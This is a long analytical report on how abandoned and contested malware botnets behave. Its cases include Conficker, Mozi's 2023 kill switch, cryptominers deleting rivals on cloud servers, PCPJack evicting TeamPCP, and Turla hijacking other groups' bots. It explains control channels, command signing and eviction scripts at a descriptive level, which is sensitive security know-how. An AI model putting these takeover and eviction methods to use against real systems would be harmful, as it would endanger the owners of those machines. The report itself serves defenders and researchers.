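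Those arrests were connected with the fake antivirus and may not have included the people who wrote Conficker. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to the worm's authors. Cluley, a security blogger rather than an investigator, wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that, as far as he knew, the company had never paid the reward and the authors were still at large.

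The April update is the last in Asghari and colleagues' timeline. They say the operators lost control of the botnet and abandoned it, which fits the A and B machines. For the C machines, "abandoned" is more accurate than "lost", since nobody had closed the peer channel. The operators most likely left because the botnet had become too well known to be worth the risk, as police had stepped up their search for the worm's authors after the fake antivirus appeared. It is unknown whether anyone still has the secret keys.

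### How many machines were left

Early counts varied widely. By early 2009 Porras and colleagues had seen 4.7 million addresses infected with version A and 6.7 million with version B, but estimated that fewer than one million and three million machines, respectively, were active. The antivirus company F-Secure had instead added up the number of computers each bot reported infecting. Porras and colleagues found that this method gave more than 27 million for just seven countries, probably because Conficker kept reinfecting its own machines and counted each attempt as a success.

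The botnet grew for more than a year after its operators fell silent. In a review of its work in 2010, the Working Group put the number of infected computers at more than five million and said its worst failure was not getting them cleaned. Asghari and colleagues later analysed the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. They used the average number of IP addresses per hour in each of 62 countries, so that computers changing addresses would not inflate the figures. In most of these countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm had apparently run out of vulnerable machines.

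After the peak, infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. Asghari and colleagues modeled this as H·e^(−γt), where H is the height of the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the decay rate. The median country had a γ of 0.009, so its infections fell by 37 percent a year and halved in about 77 weeks. The yearly decline ranged from 23 percent in the slowest countries to more than half in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the records ended. In 2015, almost seven years after the outbreak, the domain-data company Farsight Security reported in its newsletter that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely calling in.

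Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had set up national clean-up centres to help internet providers warn the owners of infected computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that Conficker disappeared faster there. The difference had a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because a botnet with no operator seemed harmless.

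Conficker's signatures kept other people from using the botnet, but other criminals could still infect its machines with their own malware. Asghari and colleagues compared six weeks of Conficker records from the end of 2014 with those of the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, and found that 15 percent of GameOver's addresses also appeared in Conficker's. Comparing the records day by day, which reduces the effect of changing addresses, gave 6 percent. Conficker had closed only the flaw that it used itself, and GameOver reached its victims through spam. A computer could therefore belong both to a botnet that nobody commanded and to one that thieves were using to empty bank accounts.

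Sinkhole counts may also be too low. When a Conficker C bot had a program to share with its peers, it stopped looking up domain names until the program expired, so it did not contact a sinkhole during that time.

### Hajime

Two worms that infected home devices, Hajime and Mozi, received commands through the file-sharing network BitTorrent, so they had no control domains for defenders to sinkhole. BitTorrent users find one another through a shared index spread across millions of computers. Defenders cannot shut the index down without disrupting ordinary file sharing, and nobody has to pay to keep it running.

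A Hajime bot joins BitTorrent like a normal user. To find its current instructions, it computes a hash from the configuration file's name and the day's date, then looks up the hash in BitTorrent's index. The index returns the addresses of other bots that have the file, and the bot downloads it from one of them and announces that it has a copy too. The channel was hidden from casual view, but anyone who had analysed the code could find it. Böck and colleagues used the same lookup to find the bots.

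Outsiders who found the channel could not use it, because Hajime bots accept only messages signed with their author's key. Hajime also blocks ports that other malware might use to infect the same device. Unlike Mirai, it came without an attack function, so its author would have had to send new code to make money from it, and there is no sign that the author did so.

Hajime has received no update since 2018. It doesn't survive a restart, so the botnet lasts only because its bots reinfect devices almost as fast as they lose them. Half of the infections that Böck and colleagues tracked in 2022 and 2023 lasted less than 5.55 hours, compared with 5 hours in 2018. Yet the botnet shrank by only 11.5 bots a day. At that rate, it would lose about 4,200 bots in a year, or 19 to 29 percent of the total, depending on which of their size measures is used. Part of the fall may come from a fault in their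 equipment, which missed some Hajime bots for about a month.

### Mozi after the arrests

Mozi, which appeared in September 2019, recognizes its own bots on BitTorrent by their user identifiers, which start with a fixed run of 8s. When one Mozi bot requests the addresses of more users from another, a third of the time it receives a configuration file instead. These files carry the operators' commands, and the bots check the operators' signature on them. Every bot also hosts a copy of the malware for its victims to download.

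Chinese police arrested Mozi's creators in June 2021. By 2023 the worm had infected more than 1.5 million devices, according to The Record, a news site that covers cybercrime. The arrests had little effect on the bots. Böck and colleagues counted them in 2022 and 2023 and found that Mozi shrank by an average of only 1.3 bots a day, or about 475 a year, which was less than 3 percent of the total. Although nobody was adding new ways to break in, Mozi still infected enough new or restarted devices to replace nearly all the bots it lost.

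Internet providers could do more against Mozi than the arrests had. On 7 December 2022 the number of Mozi bots at one provider, which had hosted up to 4,671 of them, dropped suddenly, while its 20 Hajime bots were unaffected. Böck and colleagues guessed that the provider had quarantined the infected devices or patched its routers. Ten providers hosted about 82 percent of Mozi, so a few companies acting this way could have removed most of the botnet, even though it was supposed to have no weak point.

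### The kill switch of 2023

Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. The security company ESET published an explanation that autumn on its research blog, WeLiveSecurity. On 27 September, its researchers had found a configuration file sent to Mozi bots outside the usual BitTorrent format. Someone had sent the file eight times, each time instructing the bots to download and install an update.

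The update stopped the original Mozi program and replaced it in the device's files. It also disabled remote login services, blocked several ports and changed some of the device's settings. It kept Mozi's method of surviving a restart, so a restarted device would run the replacement instead of the worm. A later version also contacted a remote server, probably so the sender could count the devices.

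The file carried a valid signature, and the update's code closely resembled Mozi's own. ESET's researchers guessed that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. In *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch*, ESET researcher Ivan Bešina argued that the one-week gap between the shutdowns in India and China showed that they were deliberate.

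Under both guesses, someone with the operators' secret key sent the command, so the sender could not have been a rival or researchers acting alone. The police had access to the creators from June 2021, which makes the second guess plausible but doesn't explain why they would wait two years. The creators could have had their own reasons for ending the botnet, such as fear of a longer sentence. Nobody has claimed responsibility.

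The dates also leave some doubt about whether this file caused the collapse in August. ESET found it in late September, and in its technical evidence it lists the server that hosted the update as first seen on 20 September. The sender may have used another server in August, or ESET may have found a later round of the same operation. The researchers identified two versions of the file, so there was evidently more than one round.

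Mozi's creators had not been free to run it for two years, but its bots still carried out the first valid command they received. Because commands had to be signed, outsiders had been unable to take over the botnet, while anyone with the signing key could still control it.

### Mozi in 2025

The shutdown was incomplete. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen report an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day during their monitoring of Mozi in 2025. They recorded what the worm sent to about 2,300 internet addresses that accepted any connection. Over about four months, they also requested lists of neighbours from Mozi bots every five minutes.

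Mohammed and colleagues consider their count of 12,501 consistent with earlier ones. It is 27 percent below the average of about 17,100 that Böck and colleagues reported for 2022 and 2023, though the two teams counted differently. It is unclear how the botnet got from the collapse of August 2023 to this figure. The kill switch may have missed many devices, or a small remainder may have spread again to devices that the update had not reached. Counts for 2024 might settle the question, but neither ESET nor Mohammed and colleagues published any.

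Half of Mozi infections lasted less than 10.44 hours, measured by an identifier that changes when a device restarts. A few devices kept the network connected. The researchers found 710 bots that each appeared more than 5,000 times in other bots' neighbour lists, and 83 of these stayed active for the whole measurement. Almost 97 percent of all bots had listed at least one of the 710. Mozi bots keep any neighbour that still answers, so a device that is never switched off appears on more and more lists.

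Mozi did not depend on rented servers, unlike a botnet that Mohammed and colleagues compared it with, which broke into web servers and still had someone running it. That botnet's malware came from seven download servers, and 2,866 addresses tried to infect the researchers' network. Mozi's copies came from 165,989 addresses. Shutting down the seven servers would probably have stopped the other botnet from spreading, at least for a time.

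Whoever has the key could still return. The two most common configuration files in circulation told bots to report to a web page that counted visitors. The address is still registered, but the page appeared to be offline. The researchers suggested that defenders could corrupt the bots' lists of neighbours, as others had done to Windows botnets a decade earlier. The researchers did not try this themselves.

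### PlugX and the price of a missing signature

The operators of PlugX, the USB worm, also left it running, but unlike Conficker it did not check who sent its commands. Sekoia's researchers bought the abandoned address for $7 and could then have told every infected computer that connected to it to delete the worm. When Porras and colleagues registered Conficker's domain names, about five times as many computers connected each day, but the researchers could only count them.

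The French and American authorities who later removed PlugX could therefore do so without the original operators' help or a secret key, an option the Conficker Working Group never had.

Until Sekoia took the address, a criminal could have bought the same control over those machines for the same price, but no published account describes anyone doing so. PlugX stayed unowned because nobody who wanted it had noticed that the address was free, or because anyone who did notice kept quiet. It is therefore much weaker evidence than Conficker that abandoned malware can stay out of anyone's control. Conficker's control domains were public knowledge within weeks, and its bots still did not accept commands from outsiders.

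### Did any orphan start to do something new?

All four worms kept running without orders, and each apparently kept doing what it was built to do. The strength of the evidence for this depends on what researchers measured.

The evidence for Conficker is indirect. Every known change, from the USB spreading in version B to the peer network in version C, came from its operators. After April 2009 the sinkhole recorded calls from machines but little about what else those machines were doing. A new way of spreading would probably have caused a sudden rise in infections, but the numbers in each country followed the smooth curves that Asghari and colleagues fitted. A change that did not affect the worm's spread could have escaped notice.

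Hajime and Mozi did show sudden rises in some networks in 2022 and 2023, similar to those that earlier researchers had seen when operators added new exploits. Böck and colleagues ruled out new exploits as the cause because neither botnet was receiving updates. In one Indian network, the first rise coincided with the appearance of a new block of addresses, so old code had probably reached newly visible devices. The team could not explain the other rises with certainty, but their best guess was that one infected device had got in behind a provider's shared address and spread the infection to its neighbours.

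Mohammed and colleagues studied Mozi more directly, downloading 413 samples and unpacking 347 of them. These fell into five variants, and no new variant or configuration file appeared during the study. In September 2025 infections rose sharply in Pakistan, where one provider went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014, mostly through an old flaw in a Netgear router. The researchers thought someone had connected a batch of outdated devices.

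Their comparison grouped the samples by the readable text inside them, such as passwords and web addresses, so it would have missed code changes that left that text alone. They also could not unpack 66 of the samples.

One detail seems to contradict the claim that nothing changed after the arrests. The flaw that Mozi tried most often in 2025 is CVE-2022-30023, and the year in a CVE number is normally the year the flaw was registered. Mozi's creators had been under arrest since June 2021. The flaw is also missing from Böck and colleagues' list of fifteen ways Mozi breaks into devices. Mohammed and colleagues took the number as a sign that the worm had not been updated for a while, and did not discuss the date of the arrests.

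There are at least two innocent explanations. Attackers can use a flaw for years before anyone registers it, and makers of cheap routers often share code, so an old attack can match the description of a flaw that someone later found in a different model. The list of fifteen came from earlier analyses, which may have missed one. If the attack was new in 2022, someone with access to Mozi's code must have added it after the arrests, and Mozi had an operator for longer than the police believed. Comparing a sample from before June 2021 with one from 2025 would show which explanation is right.

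## 2018 to 2026: Malware that removes competitors from cloud servers

By 2018 criminals were breaking into cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. A cloud server is a computer, or a share of one, that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon or Google. Mining pays according to how much computing a miner does. Two or three gangs often ran malware on the same server, and each tried to delete the others'.

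### Half a processor, half the income

Mining means computing hashes until one of them meets a target set by the currency's rules. Miners usually join a pool, which divides the rewards according to the number of hashes each member computed. Criminals mostly mine Monero, a currency that ordinary processors can mine reasonably well. They usually use a free program called XMRig.

In *Tracking the Activities of TeamTNT*, Fiser and Oliveira ran a miner on a six-core desktop computer for a day. It computed 1,000 hashes a second and earned 0.0005 Monero. A gang with miners on 1,000 servers of that speed would earn 0.5 Monero a day, or $50 if one Monero sold for $100. If a rival installed an identical miner on every server, the operating system would divide the processor evenly between the two, and each gang would earn $25 a day. Either gang could then double its income by deleting the other's miner,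 without infecting any new machines. With n equal miners on a server, removing one multiplies the income of each of the others by n / (n − 1).

The $100 price is within the range of prices at the time. Fiser and Oliveira, of the security company Trend Micro, found that a gang called TeamTNT had mined 17.86 Monero in the year to March 2021, worth between $1,100 and $3,800. They estimated that the electricity would have cost almost $12,000 on computers like the researchers' own, so the mining was profitable only because the victims paid for it. For *A Floating Battleground*, another Trend Micro study, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues ran XMRig on one of their own cloud servers, and its monthly cost rose from about $20 to $130.

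A miner can also keep earning without further commands from its operator, because its settings contain the address of the wallet that receives the coins. Fuentes and colleagues wrote that mining gangs fought over every hour of access because a few hours on a server can be profitable, whereas data theft usually takes longer to pay.

### Rocke and Pacha

As early as April 2018, a gang known as Rocke was trying to kill all other mining malware on the machines it infected, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions. In 2019 a rival called Pacha targeted Rocke specifically. Sanmillan (2019), in *Technical Analysis*, examined new versions of Pacha's malware for the security company Intezer and found lists of process names and file paths to search for and remove, including several file names that belonged to Rocke. The lists were similar to those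 Bagle had used against Netsky.

A newer feature of Pacha's malware blocked a list of internet addresses by changing the server's routing table so that traffic to them went back to the server itself. A Rocke miner that escaped deletion still couldn't reach those addresses, which included one behind a domain that Rocke had used for mining.

Sanmillan based his conclusion on these lists and did not report watching Pacha's malware remove Rocke's from a victim's server. Intezer's *War on the Cloud* inferred from the same evidence that Pacha was largely focused on disabling Rocke's miners. Unit 42 (2021), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the conflict had lasted nearly two years but did not describe individual fights.

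Unit 42 also reported that Rocke's operation started with code copied from another mining gang, 8220, and that up to 30 percent of its mining code appeared in Pacha's tools. Because the gangs borrowed so much code from each other, they would have had little trouble recognising each other's files.

### TeamTNT and Kinsing

Docker is software that runs programs in containers, which keep each program separate from the rest of the server. If an administrator leaves Docker's control interface open to the internet, anyone can start a container there. A gang called Kinsing was exploiting this mistake by early 2020. TeamTNT, which announced its campaigns on Twitter, attacked the same servers and added functions to its malware that looked for traces of Kinsing and neutralised them. Fiser and Oliveira list one of TeamTNT's campaigns as "Kinsing Killer".

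The security company Cysiv (2020) found that TeamTNT's malware also reported any process named "kinsing" to the gang's server. TeamTNT could therefore count the machines where it had found its rival's malware.

Fuentes and colleagues suggested, partly from the timing of attacks, that TeamTNT might at first have deliberately sought out servers that Kinsing had infected. This is uncertain, because a gang that scanned the internet for open Docker interfaces would often have come across Kinsing without looking for it.

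Some scripts removed more than a rival's files. Linux servers run scheduled tasks through a program called cron, which malware uses to reinstall itself after being deleted. Trend Micro analysed a script, possibly TeamTNT's, that deleted every scheduled task on the server, including the owner's, and then locked the files that held them. In September 2024 the security company Group-IB attributed a separate campaign to TeamTNT. The campaign's scripts killed mining processes and removed Docker containers, according to SC Media's *TeamTNT aims to take down cloud-based Docker containers, Kubernetes clusters*.

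By then it was hard to know who was behind a TeamTNT script. The gang had announced in November 2021 that it was quitting, and had published some of its tools on GitHub. Imitators were already active before that. Unit 42 attributed one campaign to TeamTNT in June 2021 but later reattributed it to WatchDog, a gang that had copied TeamTNT's methods and naming. Seven of the campaign's scripts ended any process that was mining for one particular wallet, then started mining for two others. Unit 42's corrected account links all three wallets to WatchDog, so the gang was probably replacing its own older miner rather than removing a competitor's.

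### Seven break-ins on one server

Fuentes and colleagues saw control of a server pass between Kinsing and 8220. Both broke in through flaws in WebLogic, Oracle's software for running business applications, and each carried a script to remove the other. Kinsing already held the server when 8220 broke in seven times within a few days, staying no longer than 13 minutes each time.

8220 kept losing servers to Kinsing because its script could not find Kinsing's files. Kinsing had started copying itself under a random name into a directory it chose separately on each server, and it deleted its setup files once mining began. 8220's script therefore left Kinsing running, and Kinsing soon removed 8220. As with MyDoom.G in 2004, the advantage was unlikely to last. Fuentes and colleagues observed that rivals usually adjust their scripts eventually.

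Trend Micro's *Cloud Systems Are the New Battleground for Crypto Mining Threat Actors* (2022) described the competition it found as "a fierce, hour-by-hour battle for resources". That describes this server well, but other gangs fought much less. Outlaw had a removal script but rarely needed it, because it got in by guessing passwords and seldom encountered Kinsing or 8220. Kek Security attacked some of the same targets as those two but rarely tried to remove their malware.

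The gangs that talked most about their rivals were not the biggest. In the first eight months of 2021, Kinsing and 8220 were the most active of the five gangs that Fuentes and colleagues tracked, while TeamTNT produced about as much activity in a month as Kinsing did in a day.

### PCPJack

On 28 April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found an unusual script on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. They were using a search rule for malware aimed at Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. The script began by deleting the tools of another gang, TeamPCP. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* (2026), published in May, named the malware after that gang.

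TeamPCP was active by September 2025. *TeamPCP* (2026), a profile by the American research organisation MITRE, describes the gang's shift in early 2026 from ransomware and cryptocurrency theft to large-scale theft of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts). The gang hid its malware in updates to tools that programmers trusted. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the tools included Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to AI models.

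PCPJack's script goes through these steps on a newly infected server:

1. It compares the server's internet address with a list of eleven addresses, so that the operator does not infect his own machines.
2. It searches the server's processes, services, file paths and containers for names linked to TeamPCP, and removes what it finds.
3. It installs the programming language Python and downloads six modules, including the worm itself.
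4. It sets the worm to restart automatically, launches it and deletes itself.

SentinelOne's researchers first considered whether another researcher had written the script to clean up after TeamPCP. They rejected this idea because the later modules stole credentials. Along with the stolen data, the worm, PCPJack, sends its operator a field labelled "PCP replaced", which records whether it evicted TeamPCP from that server. TeamTNT had earlier collected similar reports about Kinsing. PCPJack's operator may have a better count of evictions than any researcher has published for the gangs of the previous twenty years, but SentinelOne did not obtain it.

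### How PCPJack spreads and what it takes

The worm picks websites to attack from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, and tries to exploit five flaws in common web software on each one. Each infected server works through a different part of the archive, chosen by date or by an assigned number, so the operator does not have to coordinate them. Another module scans the address ranges of the large cloud providers for exposed services, including Docker and Ray, a system for running machine-learning jobs. When a service responds, the worm tries all 256 addresses in the same block. Inside a victim's network, it uses stolen login keys to move to other machines.

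PCPJack collects credentials for cloud accounts, databases, email services, cryptocurrency exchanges and workplace tools such as Slack. The same delivery server held a second toolset that also takes keys for the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. SentinelOne does not describe this second toolset removing TeamPCP's tools. Neither toolset mines cryptocurrency, which SentinelOne thought remarkable because nearly all moderately sophisticated cloud campaigns do.

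The worm posts stolen data to one channel on the messaging service Telegram and reads commands from a message pinned in another. SentinelOne does not mention any signature on the commands. The worm encrypts stolen credentials before posting them, but its author left the decryption key in the code, so anyone who got into the channel could probably have read them. SentinelOne could not test this because Telegram rejected the access token the company had found. The malware was still being distributed at the time, so some newly infected machines may have been unable to report to the operator.

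The same operation was already using hacked servers a month before SentinelOne found the script. *PCPJack Hijacked 230 AWS, GCP, and Azure Servers* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes files that the gang left open to the internet. The files record a run in March 2026 that installed a tunnelling program on 230 servers so that outsiders could route traffic through them. Another program checked whether each tunnel could reach Gmail's outgoing-mail service and sent a list of the working ones to a second server every five minutes.

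The Hacker News (2026) described the result as a covert email relay network. The gang's tests fit that description, but the files do not show that all 230 relays worked. The surviving list of tested tunnels had only five entries. Two had passed, and both led to the same Microsoft-hosted server. The list may be older than the run of 230, so the number of working relays is unknown.

### A former member?

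SentinelOne suggested that PCPJack's author could be a former TeamPCP operator. The worm attacks many of the same services that TeamPCP attacked in December 2025, before the group's best-known campaigns and a reported change in its membership. It also looks for BORING_SYSTEM, a TeamPCP item that published reports had rarely mentioned. It removes only TeamPCP's tools, though many other gangs steal credentials from cloud servers.

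Each of these points also fits an outsider. Every item on the removal list had appeared in some public report, so a careful reader could have compiled it. The services PCPJack attacks are common targets, and WatchDog had already shown that a gang could learn a rival's methods well enough to mislead researchers. SentinelOne is more cautious in its conclusion than in its opening, and writes that it has "no evidence" to suggest whether the author belonged to the group or merely knew its work. The Hacker News reported only the suggestion that the author was a former member. Code that TeamPCP had never released, or a server that both operations had used, would be stronger evidence. SentinelOne reported neither, so a former member remains a plausible guess.

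### Evicting a thief who already has the passwords

Deleting a rival's miner frees the processor at once, but the rival keeps any passwords it has already stolen. Suppose TeamPCP copies ten passwords from a server in January, and PCPJack deletes TeamPCP's tools in April and copies the same ten. Both gangs then have those passwords, and PCPJack has sole access only to ones the owner adds later. The FBI warned TeamPCP's victims that other criminals working with the gang might use stolen credentials long after the original break-in.

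Evicting a rival can therefore give a credential thief exclusive access to the server and anything added to it later, but not to what the rival has already taken. It may also help the thief avoid detection. Some TeamPCP campaigns installed miners, and a miner running at full speed can alert the owner, as a rival's spam program could. PCPJack's operator also had a use for the servers as mail relays. A grudge would explain why he targeted only one gang, but there is no direct evidence of one.

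PCPJack used a list of names to find what to remove, much as Pacha and TeamTNT had. It appears to have had little effect on TeamPCP. On 11 May 2026, within days of SentinelOne's report, TeamPCP launched another attack through software packages, according to the internet security company Akamai (2026). The gang did not need to keep control of old servers for this, because programmers installed the malware themselves with their next update. On 12 May, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub.

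## From 2019: Spies and outsiders who took over other people's bots

PCPJack's operator had to break into each server himself before he could delete TeamPCP's tools. Turla, a Russian spy group, has often skipped that work by using computers that other hackers had already infected. The American cybersecurity agency CISA attributes Turla to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The group mostly spies on foreign ministries, embassies and defence departments. It used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years, according to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024). Most of those groups were still active, but in a case in Ukraine the earlier operators had gone.

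### Andromeda, nine years on

Andromeda was a malware kit that criminals could buy in the early 2010s. Police took its network down in 2017 and arrested the alleged mastermind, a Belarusian, according to Computer Weekly. The malware stayed on many computers. In 2021 it turned up on refurbished laptops that a government scheme had given to vulnerable children in Britain.

One strain, which someone first uploaded to VirusTotal in March 2013, spreads on USB sticks, as PlugX does. By 2022 several of its control domains had lapsed, and researchers had sinkholed others. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, published an account in January 2023 of what happened next:

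1. In December 2021 someone at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in a USB stick that carried several old kinds of malware and double-clicked a shortcut disguised as a folder. This installed Andromeda, which began to contact its control domains.
2. On 19 January 2022 a buyer who hid behind a privacy service registered one of the lapsed domains.
3. For several months the new operators collected information about the bots that called and did little else. Mandiant saw their servers come online for a few days and then disappear for weeks.
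4. On 6 September the Ukrainian computer contacted another re-registered domain and downloaded Kopiluwak, a program that lists a computer's network connections, shared folders, drives and running programs.
5. On 8 September the computer downloaded Quietcanary, a backdoor that carries out commands. About 15 minutes after starting to use it, the operators were packing up files to steal. They wanted PDF, Word, Excel and text files changed since the start of 2021.

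The sender had to correct a typing error in one of the commands, so a person was probably at the keyboard. Andromeda was built to fetch programs from its control domains and run them, and Mandiant described no signature check that would have stopped a new owner of those domains. The spies therefore did not need to break into the computer or steal a key.

TechRadar's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals* reports that "hundreds" of infected machines were contacting the three domains Mandiant identified. Mandiant's own report gives no total, but says that several computers were contacting the domains and only one received the spies' tools. Mandiant was still finding Andromeda in many industries, but found suspected Turla programs only in Ukraine. It could have missed victims on networks it does not monitor.

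These bots were apparently orphaned. The computer was infected weeks before the first known registration, which suggests that Turla did not spread the infected USB sticks, although Computer Weekly wrote that it had. SecurityWeek concluded that a different group had probably caused the infection.

### Was it Turla?

Mandiant suspected Turla of running the operation but gave it a separate label, UNC4210. The main evidence is the tools. Mandiant had tracked Kopiluwak as a Turla tool since 2017, and Kaspersky had linked Quietcanary to the group in another case in 2022. Turla had also used USB sticks before and was known for studying its victims at length.

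The operators ran Kopiluwak seven times in three days, although its commands are fixed and would have returned the same information each time. They sent Quietcanary soon afterwards, which risked exposing both tools at once. Mandiant thought the operators might have been in a hurry, careless or using automated tools.

Tools are also weaker evidence of who is responsible in this field than in others, because groups steal them from each other, and Turla does so more than most. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), a catalogue entry for the campaign, describes several of the campaign's tools and tactics as consistent with Turla's past operations, but it cites only Mandiant for this. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Turla without the word "suspected", though it also relied on Mandiant's report.

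The operation's start date is less certain than the news coverage suggested. Computer Weekly stressed that it began before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but that is based on a domain registered in January, which pointed to a different server from the other two domains. One of the other two was re-registered in August, and the date for the other is unknown. Mandiant says the operators used the January domain to profile victims but does not explain how it connected the domain to them. If the January domain belonged to someone else, the earliest known date for the operation would be August.

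### Turla inside other spies' servers

Turla could use Andromeda's bots because nobody else was commanding them. When another group still runs its botnet, an attacker can break into its command server. Turla did this to an Iranian state group, often called OilRig, in 2017, and Symantec and the British and American intelligence services made the case public in 2019. The Iranian servers were in use, so Turla probably stole its access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists this case with one from 2022, in which Turla used a backdoor belonging to Tomiris, a group based in Kazakhstan, to try to install Quietcanary.

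The Pakistani case is better documented. From November 2022, Microsoft saw Turla inside servers belonging to a Pakistani spy group it calls Storm-0156. On these servers, Storm-0156 ran a program called Arsenal, which waited for infected computers to connect and could then copy files to or from them. Anyone who controlled a server could therefore use its bots. Even signed commands might not have prevented this if the operators had kept their signing key on the same server.

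Turla first installed a backdoor on the Pakistani servers. It also installed Statuezy, a program that records everything copied to the Windows clipboard, including any password an operator copies. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, then saw the Pakistani servers contacting Turla's. In August 2024 Turla used an infection that Storm-0156 had planted on a computer that March to install its own backdoor there.

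Turla used the Pakistani group's bots to install its own programs inside Afghanistan's foreign ministry, intelligence agency and consulates abroad. Microsoft saw it do this only once in India. For Indian targets, Turla mostly put its tools on servers where Storm-0156 kept files stolen from the Indian military and defence institutions, so it could read those files without commanding the Indian bots. Microsoft suggested that Russian politics or a division of territory within the FSB might explain the difference, or that it had failed to see what Turla did in India.

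Turla took over these bots, but the Pakistani operators kept using them. Microsoft does not know how Turla got into the servers. Turla would have gained little by evicting the original group, whose operators would have noticed. It made its files look like Storm-0156's by giving its backdoor file the same name and loading it with the same legitimate Windows program, so a defender who found it might blame the wrong country.

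### Rented or stolen? The Amadey bots

Amadey is criminal malware sold as a service, so customers can use it without building their own botnet. Much of the Amadey activity that Microsoft tracks ends with a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's computer. In March and April 2024, some Amadey bots in Ukraine received a Turla backdoor instead.

The bots first downloaded a small program that contained another copy of Amadey and contacted a Turla server. Turla then sent a survey tool to the machines that interested it, such as those connecting through Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian soldiers use at the front. If a machine looked valuable, Turla installed a backdoor called Tavdig and then a more capable one called Kazuar.

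Microsoft could not establish whether Turla had paid for the bots or secretly got into the criminals' control panels, but in either case the bots had not been abandoned. Microsoft noticed that Turla's program had to include the address of a separate Turla server, which suggests that Turla did not directly control the channel that Amadey used. That would be true of a paying customer, but also of a thief who had got into only part of the system.

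Microsoft thought Turla had also used a backdoor belonging to another Russia-based group, which spies on Ukrainian drone pilots. It inferred this because the backdoor and Turla's program appeared on the same military device close together in January 2024, but it did not see the backdoor download the program. If the inference is right, the group may have let Turla use the backdoor, though nobody has shown an agreement between them.

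### Spies and spammers on the same routers

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, is separate from the FSB. One of its hacking units, known as APT28 or Pawn Storm, used hundreds of home and office routers to hide where its attacks came from. The US Justice Department disrupted the network in January 2024 and wrote that the GRU had not built it from scratch.

Criminals had infected the Ubiquiti routers with malware called Moobot. They got in because the owners had never changed the factory password. Russia's GRU then installed its own scripts through Moobot and used the routers for espionage. With a court's permission, the FBI also used Moobot to copy and delete the stolen data and malicious files.

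Trend Micro's *Router Roulette* describes what appears to be the same botnet without naming Moobot. It dates the botnet to 2016 and Pawn Storm's access to April 2022. The criminals running the botnet had exploited the router owners' default passwords and installed SSHDoor, a modified version of the program that handles remote logins. SSHDoor accepts an extra password set by whoever installed it and records the passwords of legitimate users. The criminals had taken a copy from a public website and barely changed its default password, so Trend Micro thought Pawn Storm had probably guessed it.

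The Justice Department wrote that the GRU got into the routers through Moobot, while Trend Micro thought it used the backdoor passwords. Both could be true, since a router can carry more than one infection. In the Justice Department's statement, Attorney General Merrick Garland said that Russian intelligence had "turned to criminal groups" for help, which suggests an arrangement. Trend Micro's explanation does not require one, and neither account documents a payment. The GRU and the criminals certainly shared the routers, but the GRU more likely stole its access than rented it.

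Trend Micro found Pawn Storm and two criminal groups on some of the routers at the same time. One criminal group used the routers for scanning, data theft and cryptocurrency mining, and the other rented out connections through them as a proxy service. Packet Storm's *Hacker Free For All Fights For Control Of Home And Office Routers* notes that it was unclear whether either group had installed Moobot. If neither had, three criminal groups had infected the same routers independently.

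The miners and spammers in earlier sections removed rivals because a second program took part of their income. A spy who uses a router as a relay has a reason to leave the criminals alone, because their traffic helps hide the spy's own. Trend Micro saw advertisements for illegal pharmacies and emails aimed at government officials coming from routers in the same botnet. An investigator who traced an email to one of these routers could easily have blamed the spammers.

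After the FBI's operation, the botnet's original operator moved some surviving bots to a new server in early February 2024, and Trend Micro found more than 350 rented servers that were still infected. Pawn Storm also kept access to many compromised devices. It did not depend on criminals to break into devices for it. The Justice Department later announced the disruption of another network of routers, which it said the same GRU unit had compromised.

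### Outsiders who broke botnets

In 2020 outsiders interfered with two live criminal botnets, Phorpiex and Emotet, apparently to stop them. In January, news reports described someone taking over Phorpiex's command system and instructing the infected Windows computers to remove the malware. In July someone began putting harmless animated pictures in place of files that Emotet's spam emails led people to download.

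If the reports about Phorpiex were right, the intruder fully took over the botnet by using the bots' own command channel. The person who sabotaged Emotet did not need to control any bots. Swapping the files stopped new infections but left existing bots with their operators, who were still running Emotet when police took it down in 2021. Nobody has publicly identified the people responsible in either case. A rival gang would have had as much reason as a vigilante to sabotage either botnet, though a rival who could command Phorpiex's bots would more likely have kept them.

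KmsdBot's own operators broke it with a mistyped command, though it appears in lists of botnets that researchers brought down. It infected computers by guessing weak passwords, mined cryptocurrency and flooded websites with traffic. In November 2022 the internet company Akamai was monitoring the botnet's commands and saw one with no space between a website's name, www.bitcoin.com, and the port number, 443.

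The bot splits each command at the spaces. This command should have produced eight pieces, but it produced seven because the name and port had run together. The bot crashed when it tried to read a piece that did not exist. *Accidentally Crashing a Botnet* (Cashdollar, 2022) describes how Akamai confirmed the cause. The researchers changed the control address in a copy of the malware so that it connected to a machine in their laboratory, sent it the same faulty command, and watched it crash in the same way.

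In Dark Reading's *Malware Authors Inadvertently Take Down Own Botnet*, Cashdollar said that the people running KmsdBot had crashed it by accident. Akamai's researchers sent commands only to their own copy, but Akamai also wrote that "we rendered it useless", which caused some of the confusion. The operators' command probably stopped every bot connected at the time. KmsdBot did not install itself to survive a restart, so its operators had to infect the machines again, and they did return. Akamai later found a new version that also looked for internet-connected household devices.

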